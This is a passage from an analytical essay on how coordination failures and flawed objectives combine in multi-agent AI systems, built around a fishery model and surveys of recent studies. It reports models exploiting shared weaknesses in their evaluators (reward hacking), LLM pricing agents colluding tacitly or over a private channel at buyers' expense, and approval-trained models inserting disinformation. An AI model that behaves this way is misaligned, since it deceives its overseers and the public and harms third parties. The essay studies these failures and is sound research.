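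The benefit of combining proxies depends on how independent their errors are. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. If each reward model is right on average, training on the mean of n of them approaches the result of training on the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding more reward models that share a bias instead moves the result toward that of training on the biased reward.

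Shared errors do harm only when they favour some answers over others. Averaging the evaluators' scores doesn't remove these errors, and a system can learn to exploit them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if all the evaluators score every answer to a question too highly by the same amount, the best answer still gets the highest score.

In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models jointly evaluated another model's solutions to mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. But with further training, accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The model had apparently found weaknesses its evaluators shared.

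### How similar are different models?

Language models make many of the same errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore provide less of the diversity that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues want.

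A standard formula shows what this does to a group. If n members are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 on a panel of nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded on forecasts and were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

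Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of different models had a correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula makes three of them equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

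Even the average correlation can make a group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a problem that every model gets wrong. The 5.2 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 problems.

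These studies also partly support the case for diversity. Chen found that groups of models gained from members that failed on different questions, not just from having more members. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing models for their differences removed some wrong answers from majority votes, although it found little diversity to exploit across 20 providers.

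Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers, not wrong objectives. Two models could make the same mistakes in law or mathematics and still pursue different goals if their designers gave them different ones. The experiments with evaluators are more relevant because the models' judgements served as the objective, and several evaluators failed together.

### The claim after these replies

Shared long-term goals can recover most of the 4 units if damage to the seabed soon reduces the income the crews already care about. Crews with different views of the damage might also recover some of the 4, provided that their errors differ and they settle on a plan together. The original claim, that shared long-term goals can recover the 12 units but not the 4, is therefore too strong.

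Sharing an objective does not by itself correct it, because sharing adds no information about what the objective leaves out. That information has to come from someone who restates the goal, from later results that the group already measures, or from a member who sees things differently. If the damage falls only on species that nobody sells, and both crews count only income, they will still go out for six days even if they pool all their earnings and plan a century ahead.

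## What happens when both failures occur together?

In the fishery described so far, both faults keep the boats at sea too long. Each crew ignores the income it takes from the other, and both ignore the seabed. Faults can also push in opposite directions, so that one hides the other. A shared goal that removes only one may then leave people worse off.

### Two faults that cancel out

Suppose that trawling does no damage, and that each day at sea instead gives the people who buy the fish 4 units of benefit beyond what they pay. The boats' incomes are the same as before, so the true value of a season is now

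X(12 − X) + 4X = X(16 − X).

The true value peaks at 64 when X = 8. Selfish boats already go out for eight days in total, so they reach this maximum without considering the buyers. Boats that share the income goal cut back to six days, and the true value falls to 60.

| What each boat maximises | Days at sea (X) | Joint income | Buyers' benefit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own income | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
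| Joint income | 6 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Its own income plus 4 for each of its own days | 10.7 | 14.2 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Joint income plus buyers' benefit | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Repairing only one of the failures makes the season worse than repairing neither. The second row shows the result of repairing only the coordination externality. The third shows the result of repairing only the specification error, for example with a subsidy of 4 units a day, while the boats stay selfish.

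At eight days, both faults are present but there is no proxy failure, because no other choice would serve the true goal better. Someone who inspected only the fleet's accounts would see that it earned 32 units of income when it could have earned 36, and might reasonably advise the crews to cooperate. If they did, income would rise by 4 and the buyers would lose 8.

The faults cancel exactly only when the benefit is 4 units a day, but they can hide each other without cancelling exactly. With a benefit of 3 or 5 units a day, selfish boats would fall short of the best value by only 0.25, while boats sharing the income goal would fall short by 2.25 or 6.25 respectively.

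### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* notes that, in practice, removing one of two distortions may not help and that adding another distortion may improve the outcome.

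James Buchanan applied this kind of reasoning to pollution in 1969. A monopolist that pollutes ignores the harm to its neighbours, which makes output too high, but it also holds back output to keep its price up, which makes output too low. A tax on the pollution corrects the first problem but makes the second worse.

Suppose a monopolist has no production costs and can sell Q tonnes at a price of 12 − Q per tonne. Its revenue, Q(12 − Q), is highest at 6 tonnes. If each tonne does 6 units of damage, 6 tonnes is also the best output for society, because the last tonne is worth 6 to its buyer and does 6 of harm. A Pigouvian tax of 6 per tonne would be right for a competitive industry, which would otherwise produce 12 tonnes. But the monopolist would cut its output to 3 tonnes in response to the tax, and the net value to society would drop from 18 to 13.5.

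The textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* draws the same contrast between a competitive market, which always produces too much of a pollutant, and a market without full competition, which may produce too much or too little.

In the fishery with an omitted benefit, the roles are reversed. Competition between the boats makes the total too high for the fishers themselves, while their neglect of the buyers would make it too low. A planner who maximises the fishers' joint income behaves like Buchanan's monopolist.

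*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* also contains a complaint that the theory is better suited to academic exercises than to real public decisions. The complaint is partly fair, because we can't tell from the theorem alone whether a particular repair will help. We also need to know the direction and rough size of each fault's effect.

### Sellers who cooperate at the buyers' expense

The boats compete like two firms whose combined output sets the price, so crews that share the income goal are in effect a cartel. Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets suggest that such cartels can form without anyone asking for one.

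In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent's instructions made its firm's long-run profit the top priority. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, explained how demand worked or said that the competitor was a machine. They could communicate only through their prices. Each saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round.

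The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive equilibrium. With the first version, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn, and prices sometimes went higher than that owner would choose.

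Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm charges about 47 per cent more than its costs in the competitive equilibrium, while a single owner would charge about 92 per cent more. The higher price raises joint profit by about half. By economists' usual measure for this kind of formula, buyers lose about 1.7 units for every unit the sellers gain.

Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this worry affected prices, they rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut or raised its price, the agents also tended to move their own prices in the same direction over several rounds.

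This is close to the repeated fishery, where two selfish skippers hold back because they expect retaliation. The agents had long-term goals but did not share them. Even so, their attention to long-run profit and fear of a price war had much the same effect as a shared goal, and this was enough to hurt the buyers in this market. The result also held when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, and with the much later model GPT-5.2.

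In Anthropic's pricing game, such reasoning was explicit in the private channel. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to arrange who would cover which niches. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents divided the market similarly when they chose how much of several products to sell. Their problem was the same as the boats', except that the boats catch only one kind of fish.

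The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's agents that had no private channel and matched one another's prices to the penny. Fierce competition would also lead sellers with identical costs to charge identical prices, so the strength of the evidence depends on how far those prices were above the wholesale price. Anthropic gives no figures for profits or for buyers' losses.

### How competition can favour the proxy

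Competition protects buyers in these markets, but elsewhere it can drive agents away from the true goal, because the agents who win are those who pursue the proxy most single-mindedly.

In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) simulated both failures together with 100 agents. The agents could be scientists who want to produce sound research but whose careers depend on their publication records.

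Each agent has a practice, meaning a habitual way of working, which the model treats as a direction. One direction raises the proxy most efficiently and another serves the goal most efficiently. The angle between them, γ, measures how poor the proxy is. An agent that puts in effort e, with a practice at an angle θ from the proxy direction, produces

proxy = e·cos θ and goal = e·cos(γ − θ).

If γ is 45°, 10 units of effort aimed entirely at either the goal or the proxy yield 10 units of that one and 7.1 of the other. If γ is 90°, effort aimed at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it harms the goal.

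In the first of each round's two stages, agents adjust their effort. The intensity of competition, c, is the share of agents that count as losers, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth by proxy score are winners. Agents like being above the cut-off and dislike being below it, and a shortfall weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus. They may also get some satisfaction, set by g, from serving the goal itself. They weigh all this against the burden of effort, which is lighter for more talented agents.

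The second stage is selection. In the main runs, each loser has a 10 per cent chance per round of being removed from the profession. A newcomer takes the vacant place and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change. Newcomers do not inherit talent, so over many rounds selection can change practices much more than it changes talent.

The model contains both faults. The specification error is the angle between the proxy and the goal. The coordination externality comes from the cut-off, which depends on how everyone performs. When one agent works harder, the cut-off rises for the rest, who must then work harder just to keep their places.

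Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with γ at 45° and agents that cared only about competing. Competition served the goal best at a moderate intensity, around c = 0.6. Agents worked harder as competition rose to that level. Above it, many fell so far below the cut-off that they gave up. The most goal-oriented agents were especially likely to give up, even if they were talented. Practices also drifted towards the proxy, and did so faster when competition was fiercer.

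With a worse proxy, the proxy score became a bad guide to the best level of competition. At γ = 90°, the score still peaked near c = 0.6, although much less competition was best for the goal. At angles above 90°, competition could seriously undermine the goal.

In longer runs of 10,000 rounds, Braganza set γ at 45° and gave the agents a moderate concern for the goal (g = 1). The drift then stopped before practices became entirely proxy-oriented. Agents that moved further towards the proxy knew they contributed less to the goal, so they had less reason to work hard and more often lost their places. The best intensity of competition fell to about 0.2.

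Agents ended up with about the same practices at every intensity of competition, and easing the competition only slowed the drift toward them. Braganza calls this state lock-in because the system stays where it is even though agents value the goal and know how little they contribute to it. When agents could choose their practices as well as their effort, the same concern for the goal kept practices about twice as far from pure proxy-seeking as when they could choose only their effort.

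The advantage of moderate competition disappeared when Braganza made satisfaction rise steadily with the proxy score and changed the rule for selection. Drift was still faster under fierce competition, and concern for the goal could still limit it. Braganza also cites contest experiments in which stronger competition shifted people's effort towards sabotage, which fits the general pattern. But the model does not estimate these effects for science or any other real profession.

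Agents here share a concern for the true goal. If they shared their proxy scores instead, they might compete less to stay above the cut-off, but they would have no new reason to care about sound research.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention makes them less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", about competition that makes people sacrifice things they value.

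They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote pitches for electronic goods from product descriptions. In the election task, it wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and in the social media task, it wrote posts about news articles. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

For each item, the model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, the model competed against its untrained version on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

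The table pairs gains and harms from text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of the contests.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Harm | Before (% of messages) | After (% of messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
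| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one example, the trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The check for disinformation looked for numbers that did not appear in the source, so it would catch an error like this but might miss other kinds of deceit.

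Five of the six harms in the table increased, but not in proportion to the gains. Llama gained more attention on social media while producing less disinformation. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. Llama's 0.32-point increase in misrepresentation is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated checks of the untrained model's messages (0.45).

With this method, populist language also rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in both models' campaign statements, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point.

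The abstract makes the results look more uniform than they are. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's harms. Its three social media figures all come from the same model and method.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The models again learned to win. Compared with the untrained models, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

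The gain in sales, at least, carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. The test measured only persuasion, so it does not show whether people would have noticed and punished the false claims.

### Was competition the cause?

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but they compared the trained models only with the same models before training. They had no non-competitive control, such as a model trained to raise the combined sales of two sellers or one trained on messages picked at random.

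The training hardly requires a competitor, because both messages came from the same model and the researchers kept the one the audience liked better. A shop with no rivals could test two drafts of an advertisement in the same way. The proxy would be the audience's approval, which would leave out accuracy, and this specification error alone might teach the model to exaggerate.

Competition could still matter in a real market of this kind. Each simulated customer had to choose one of the two products, so total sales were fixed. Separate owners would each gain from a pitch that only moved a customer from the other seller to their own, but a single owner of both sellers would not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but it cannot show how much of the effect is due to competition and how much to the proxy.

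### When sharing a goal helps and when it hurts

In the fishery, the answer depends on how an extra day at sea affects outsiders. Let b be this effect per day, which income leaves out, with negative values for damage and positive values for a benefit. For a total of X days, the true value is X(12 + b − X). The best total is 6 + b/2 days, and the loss is the square of the difference between X and that total.

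| Omitted effect per day (b) | Best total (days) | Loss with selfish boats | Loss with a shared income goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (damaged seabed) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (benefit to buyers) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Sharing the income goal helps if b is below 2 and hurts if b is above 2. At exactly 2, full sharing and pure selfishness are equally good, but partial sharing is better. If each crew gives the other's income a weight of 3/7, they go out for seven days, which produces the best total.

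The first row also shows how the faults strengthen each other. Selfishness without seabed damage causes a loss of 4 units, as does the wrong objective when there is damage but the income goal is shared. Together they cause a loss of 16, because both push the total in the same direction and each further day does more harm than the last.

Cooperation reduces overfishing and whatever damage comes with it, because selfish agents fish too much. In groups where selfish agents do too little, cooperation increases their activity and any damage it causes. The two business partners who each preferred to rest will work if they care enough about each other, and each hour will be worth $10 to the pair. If each hour also does $15 of damage to the neighbours, their work makes everyone together $5 worse off per hour. The teams in the AI organizations experiment may be a milder case, since with some models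 they served the client better than single agents did but treated outsiders worse.

Whether cooperation between firms stops deceptive selling depends largely on where the extra customers come from. Suppose an exaggerated advertisement costs a firm 1 unit and brings in 3 units of profit before that cost. A selfish firm will run it. If all the extra customers come from a rival and the two firms share their profits, they lose 1 unit between them by running it, so they have reason to stop. If more than a third of the extra profit comes from people who would otherwise have bought nothing, the advertisement is profitable for the pair as well. The firms will then keep deceiving people, and may do so more effectively if they share what they know about which exaggerations work.

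## How can an experiment tell the two apart?

An observer can rarely tell from a group's results alone whether it needs more cooperation, a better objective or both. In the original fishery, where each day at sea does 4 units of damage to the seabed, the observer sees only that two boats go out for eight days in total and that the season is worth nothing. An experimenter can learn more by changing one feature of the group at a time and measuring how much of the 16-unit loss remains.

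### Four tests

The table shows the predicted result of each test for a group with only one of the failures, and what happens to the two boats, which have both.

| Change | Coordination externality only | Specification error only | True value in the fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner pursues the same proxy | Loss disappears | No change | Rises from 0 to 12 |
| Agents share all their rewards | Loss disappears | No change | Rises from 0 to 12 |
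| More agents join | Loss per agent grows | Loss per agent stays the same | 12, 0 and −9 for one, two and three boats |
| Experimenter corrects the proxy, agents stay selfish | No change | Loss disappears | Rises from 0 to 14.2 |

When one planner runs both boats for income, the loss from separate interests disappears, and the remaining 4 units are specification error. We can check this test with the proxy score, joint income, which should rise from 32 to 36. The single agents in the AI organizations experiment would fail this check because they gave up business value for ethics.

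Researchers can raise reward sharing in steps and measure true value at each level, instead of comparing only two levels. The loss that remains at full sharing estimates the specification error. If true value peaks before full sharing, the two faults probably push in opposite directions, as they do when buyers benefit from extra fishing.

Willis and colleagues ran a test of this kind starting with selfish agents, so any that ended up cooperating had to abandon selfish habits first. They then looked for the smallest amount of sharing at which the group's total reward was statistically no worse than the best they had measured. Because total reward is just the sum of what the agents already pursued, this procedure can detect an externality but would miss a specification error. A fleet that stops at six days would count as fully repaired.

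An experiment can vary the number of agents without a planner or a change to anyone's objective. A single boat has no other boat to harm, so if it is run competently, its loss of 4 must come from its objective. The loss grows to 16 with two boats and 25 with three. This growth also depends on the faulty objective, because going from one boat to three lowers true value by 21 units when the boats ignore the seabed but by only 4 when they count the damage.

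Total loss can also grow without agents interfering with each other. Ten rat farmers who never meet will breed ten times as many rats as one, so the table uses loss per agent. Adding agents may also change what the group can achieve. In the Clean Up world, total reward rose as players joined because Willis and colleagues had scaled apple growth to the number of players. It also rose in the mushroom world, where eating mushrooms makes more of them grow. Neither increase rules out an externality, since a well-run group of the same size might have gained more.

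To correct the proxy while the crews stay selfish, the experimenter subtracts 4 units from a boat's income for each of its own days at sea. Boat 1's crew then maximises x1(8 − X), so the first-order condition is 8 − X − x1 = 0. Adding boat 2's condition gives 16 − 3X = 0, so the boats go out for about 5.3 days in total, with a true value of 14.2. The experimenter must add only the missing damage, because telling the crews to maximise the true value of the whole season would correct both faults at once. It would bring the total to four days, but it would also make each crew care about the other's income.

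### Combining the repairs

The experiment has a two-by-two design in which rewards are either shared or not and the proxy is either corrected or not. Each cell of the table shows the true value, with days at sea in brackets.

| Objective | Selfish boats | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0 (8) | 12 (6) |
| Income minus seabed damage | 14.2 (5.3) | 16 (4) |

If the experimenter introduces sharing first, true value rises by 12, and correcting the proxy then adds 4. If the experimenter corrects the proxy first, true value rises by 14.2, and sharing then adds only 1.8. The externality therefore accounts for either 12 or 1.8 of the 16 lost units, depending on which repair comes first.

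Both accounts add up to 16. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with the same problem in forecasting, notes that every order gives an exact breakdown of the total. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), theory does not favour any particular order.

The order matters because both repairs keep the boats in port, and each extra day in port is worth less than the one before. Cutting the total from eight days to seven adds 7 units of true value, while cutting it from five to four adds only 1, so whichever repair comes first is credited with the most valuable days.

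Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, shows that the order makes a difference exactly when the factors interact. He defines the interaction as the total change minus the change that each factor produces alone. For the two repairs, this is

16 − 12 − 14.2 = −10.2.

The minus sign means that the repairs overlap by 10.2 units. If we instead start from the well-run fishery and add the faults, selfishness alone causes a loss of 1.8 units and the wrong objective alone causes a loss of 4. The other 10.2 units are lost only when both faults are present.

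Biewen gives East Germany after reunification as an extreme case. Unemployment rose sharply, and so did the income gap between people with jobs and people without. Higher unemployment would have changed the distribution of income very little if incomes had stayed as nearly equal as they were in 1990, but its effect was very large given the incomes of a few years later. No single figure can therefore describe how much of the change was due to unemployment.

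### What an average over the orders means

Many researchers deal with the problem by averaging over the possible orders. This gives (12 + 1.8)/2 = 6.9 units for the externality and (4 + 14.2)/2 = 9.1 units for the specification error. Each average is called a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method has. The contributions add up to the total. They do not depend on the order. A factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing. If the outcome is the sum of two others, each factor's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two. With two factors, the average splits the interaction in half, so the externality gets 1.8 + 5.1 and the specification error gets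 4 + 5.1.

The expected gain from sharing is 6.9 if a coin toss decides which repair comes first, but this average doesn't predict the result of any particular decision. Suppose that arranging for the boats to share their income costs 10 units. This is worth doing if nobody can correct the proxy, because sharing alone adds 12, but not if somebody has already corrected it, because sharing then adds only 1.8. Someone who relied on the average would refuse in both cases and be wrong in the first.

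*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment made in "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". An experimenter who knows which repair is available, or which has already been made, has no reason to disregard that knowledge.

The average also depends on how the experimenter lists the faults. Suppose the 4 units of damage consist of 2 units to coral and 2 to sponges, and the experimenter treats these as two separate omissions. There are now three repairs and six possible orders. The average for the externality falls from 6.9 to 6.6, although the fishery is the same.

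Averages are even harder to interpret when a repair can do harm. In the fishery whose buyers gain 4 units a day, the two faults cancel out, so making both repairs changes nothing. The averages are 1.6 for sharing and −1.6 for correcting the proxy, even though either repair alone makes the season worse. Audoly and colleagues likewise warn against reading the contributions as shares of a total when some may be negative. Reporting all four cells is safer, because readers can then work out both orders, the interaction and the average.

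### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues measure how well a group is set up and how well it plays, rather than repairing one fault at a time. In their delegation games, each person, or principal, leaves every choice to one machine. One table lists each outcome's value to the people, and another lists its value to the machines. The researchers define four measures, each equal to 1 at its best.

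| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How closely a machine's preferences match its own principal's |
| Individual capability (IC) | How close a machine comes to its best reply, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How closely the machines' preferences match the goal of raising their total payoff |
| Collective capability (CC) | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the machines close by cooperating |

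To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale the payoffs by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, which doesn't change what anyone prefers. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the machine's rescaled payoffs and the person's. In their example of two self-driving cars, one car favours the motorway although its passenger likes the beach road, and its alignment is 1/3. The other car serves its passenger better and has an alignment of 5/6. The cars' collective alignment is 1/3, because both want the motorway to themselves.

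Their Theorem 1 sets an upper limit on how much the people lose:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

Here w is the average payoff of the n machines and ŵ is the average payoff of the n people. A star marks the best joint outcome, so the left side is how far the people's average payoff falls short of the best they could get together. The terms on the right mean the following.

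| Term | Source of loss |
|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Machines want something different from their principals; m̂ᵢ is the strength of person i's preferences and K is a constant |
| w₀ − wₑ | Machines make mistakes; w₀ is the worst equilibrium for perfectly rational machines and wₑ is the worst for machines with these capabilities |
| (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) | Machines fail to cooperate; w⋆ − w₀ is the gap between their best joint outcome and their worst equilibrium |
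| R | Machines weigh one person's interests against another's differently from the way the people's average does |

The factor r, which converts the machines' payoffs into the people's, disappears if the same conversion rate applies to every pair or if the machines are perfectly aligned with one another. If neither condition holds, perfectly aligned and capable machines may still choose an outcome that is not the best for the people on average, even though no other outcome would make one person better off without making another worse off.

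The value that a repair would recover can differ from the size of the corresponding term. Suppose each boat has its own principal, whose goal is that boat's income minus the damage it does to the seabed. At eight days, the boats' joint income is 4 units below its maximum, and the cooperation term measures only this shortfall. Cooperation would add 12 units of true value, because it would also reduce the damage to the seabed by 8 units. In the theorem, those 8 units fall under the alignment term.

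The machines' loss also does not determine the people's loss. If the two cars' payoffs total 7, one unit below their maximum, the passengers may fall short of their own maximum of 10 by as little as 0.875 units or as much as 4.5. The smaller loss occurs when the car whose passenger likes the beach road gives up the motorway.

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated games. In one set of simulations, they varied one measure at a time while keeping the others at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The people's average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's upper limit was further from the actual losses in the larger games. But random games are unlike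 a fishery, where everyone is tempted to overuse the same resource, so the simulations cannot show which measure would matter most there.

The researchers also asked how well an observer could estimate the four measures from a record of choices and payoffs. They found that alignment is much easier to infer than capability. To estimate alignment, the observer only has to compare the machines' payoffs with the people's in the recorded outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing how much better or worse the machines could have done, in outcomes that may never have occurred.

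An observer needs to see the agents alone to learn how capable each one is, and together to learn how well they cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees both. They also assume that no payoff is negative. The lowest observed group payoff divided by the highest then gives an upper limit on collective capability. This works only if the agents eventually produce the full range of outcomes they are capable of. If two boats go out for eight days every season, their lowest and highest joint incomes are both 32, so the ratio is 1, the same as for a perfectly cooperative fleet.

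### The biased price of anarchy

Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, measure the combined effect of both failures with a single ratio, the biased price of anarchy. They assume that agents act on costs that may differ from the true ones. The ratio is the true cost of the worst equilibrium the agents reach, divided by the lowest possible true cost. If the agents act on the true costs, it equals the ordinary price of anarchy.

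One of their examples is a version of Braess's road network with very many drivers. The time on each narrow road is the square of the share of drivers using it, and each wide road always takes 1 unit. Drivers who know this all take the shortcut and need 2 units each. The lowest possible average is about 1.23, so the ratio of actual to lowest possible time is about 1.63. If drivers instead plan as if traffic were three times as heavy as it is, they avoid the shortcut and split equally between the old routes, which takes 1.25 units. This lowers the ratio to about 1.02, so their error about traffic offsets most of the harm they do one another.

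Another example has only two roads. One always takes 1 unit of time. The other takes 0.02 units multiplied by the share of drivers on it, but drivers plan as if its traffic were 100 times as heavy as it is. Half of them therefore take the slow road, and the average time is 0.505 units, about 25 times the 0.02 units it would be if everyone took the fast one. This ratio would grow without limit if the fast road kept getting faster and drivers overestimated its traffic by enough that half of them still avoided it. Correctly informed drivers would all take the fast road without any coordination, so the loss is due entirely to the drivers' overestimate.

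The biased price of anarchy can therefore be close to 1 even when there are two large faults, if they offset each other, and a high value isn't enough to tell which fault is to blame. It helps to also calculate the ordinary price of anarchy for the true costs, which measures how well selfish agents would do with the right objective. In the fishery, this ratio is 16/14.2, or about 1.13, for selfish boats with a corrected proxy. With the income proxy, the ratio is 16/0, which is undefined, so the loss in units is more useful in that case.

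The bias may have different causes. Meir and Parkes allow the two sets of costs to differ because the agents are mistaken or because the analyst cares about something the agents do not. Their framework also covers drivers who pay tolls or care about others. On roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic, drivers who plan for twice the real traffic cause no loss, because the extra delay they imagine equals the delay they impose on everyone else. A low ratio may therefore reflect altruism, a toll or an overestimate of traffic.

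### Other causes that look the same

Weak capability can look like unwillingness to cooperate. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 30 per cent as many tasks as a simple program. The figure rose to 86 per cent when a program made the agents' requests for them, but was 26 per cent when a program answered every request. These agents were willing to share information but bad at requesting it and submitting finished work. The o3 groups had the opposite problem, but comparing only the totals makes both models look uncooperative.

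Agents with no private interests can still miscoordinate and cause a loss that a planner would remove. Two crews that share the income goal but misjudge each other's plans may fish for eight days in total, as selfish boats would. In both cases, a planner would raise true value from 0 to 12. Tests that use several copies of one model are particularly vulnerable to miscoordination. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes identical agents that saw the same situation and picked the same option. In a cooking game, they all went to one station and nobody prepared the ingredients it needed.

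Planners also often know more than the agents they replace. *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for embodied agents such as robots, compared separate agents with a central planner that received all their observations. Communication between the separate agents generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a common view. Coordination also became harder as teams grew from two agents to four, so a loss that grows with the number of agents is not necessarily a coordination externality.

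An experiment can compare selfish agents, separate agents with a shared goal, and a single planner with the same goal. If the agents really adopt the shared goal, their improvement over the selfish agents comes from removing the externality, and any further improvement under the planner comes from better coordination or information. The planner should run on the same model as the agents and have no more information or computing time than the agents have combined. A more capable planner might exploit the proxy in ways the agents missed, and true value could then fall even though the externality is gone.

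Horizon error is harder to separate from an externality because the two can combine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents that drained a shared energy reserve with two calculated benchmarks: a planner acting for all four users, and a group of selfish users who each planned ahead. The table shows the results when energy was scarcest, for two weights the users might give each round relative to the one before.

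| Weight on the next round | One planner | Selfish users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Reserve lasts | Reserve lasts |
| 0.90 | Reserve lasts | Reserve runs down |

In these calculations, neither impatience nor selfishness alone drains the reserve. Correcting either one removes the whole loss, so the loss can't be attributed to just one of them. An experimenter who compared the agents only with the planner would attribute the loss to the externality and overlook the short horizon.

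The real agents drained the reserve much as impatient, selfish users would, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve renews itself and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. Increasing reasoning effort reduced the shortfall by more than three quarters for the Gemini agents but did not help the GPT or Grok agents. The benchmarks are also simplified, because the calculated users could only follow fixed rules, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they needed.

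Finally, experimenters often have only a proxy for the true goal. Suppose they detect only half of the damage to the seabed, or 2 units a day. They would then value a season at X(10 − X), which gives 16 for selfish boats, 24 for boats with a shared income goal and 25 for the best possible season by this measure. Selfish boats would appear to lose 9 units, and sharing the income goal would appear to reduce the loss to 1. The true losses are 16 and 4, so specification error would appear to cause a ninth of the selfish boats' loss instead of a quarter. If the experimenters detected none of the damage, sharing would appear to eliminate the loss.

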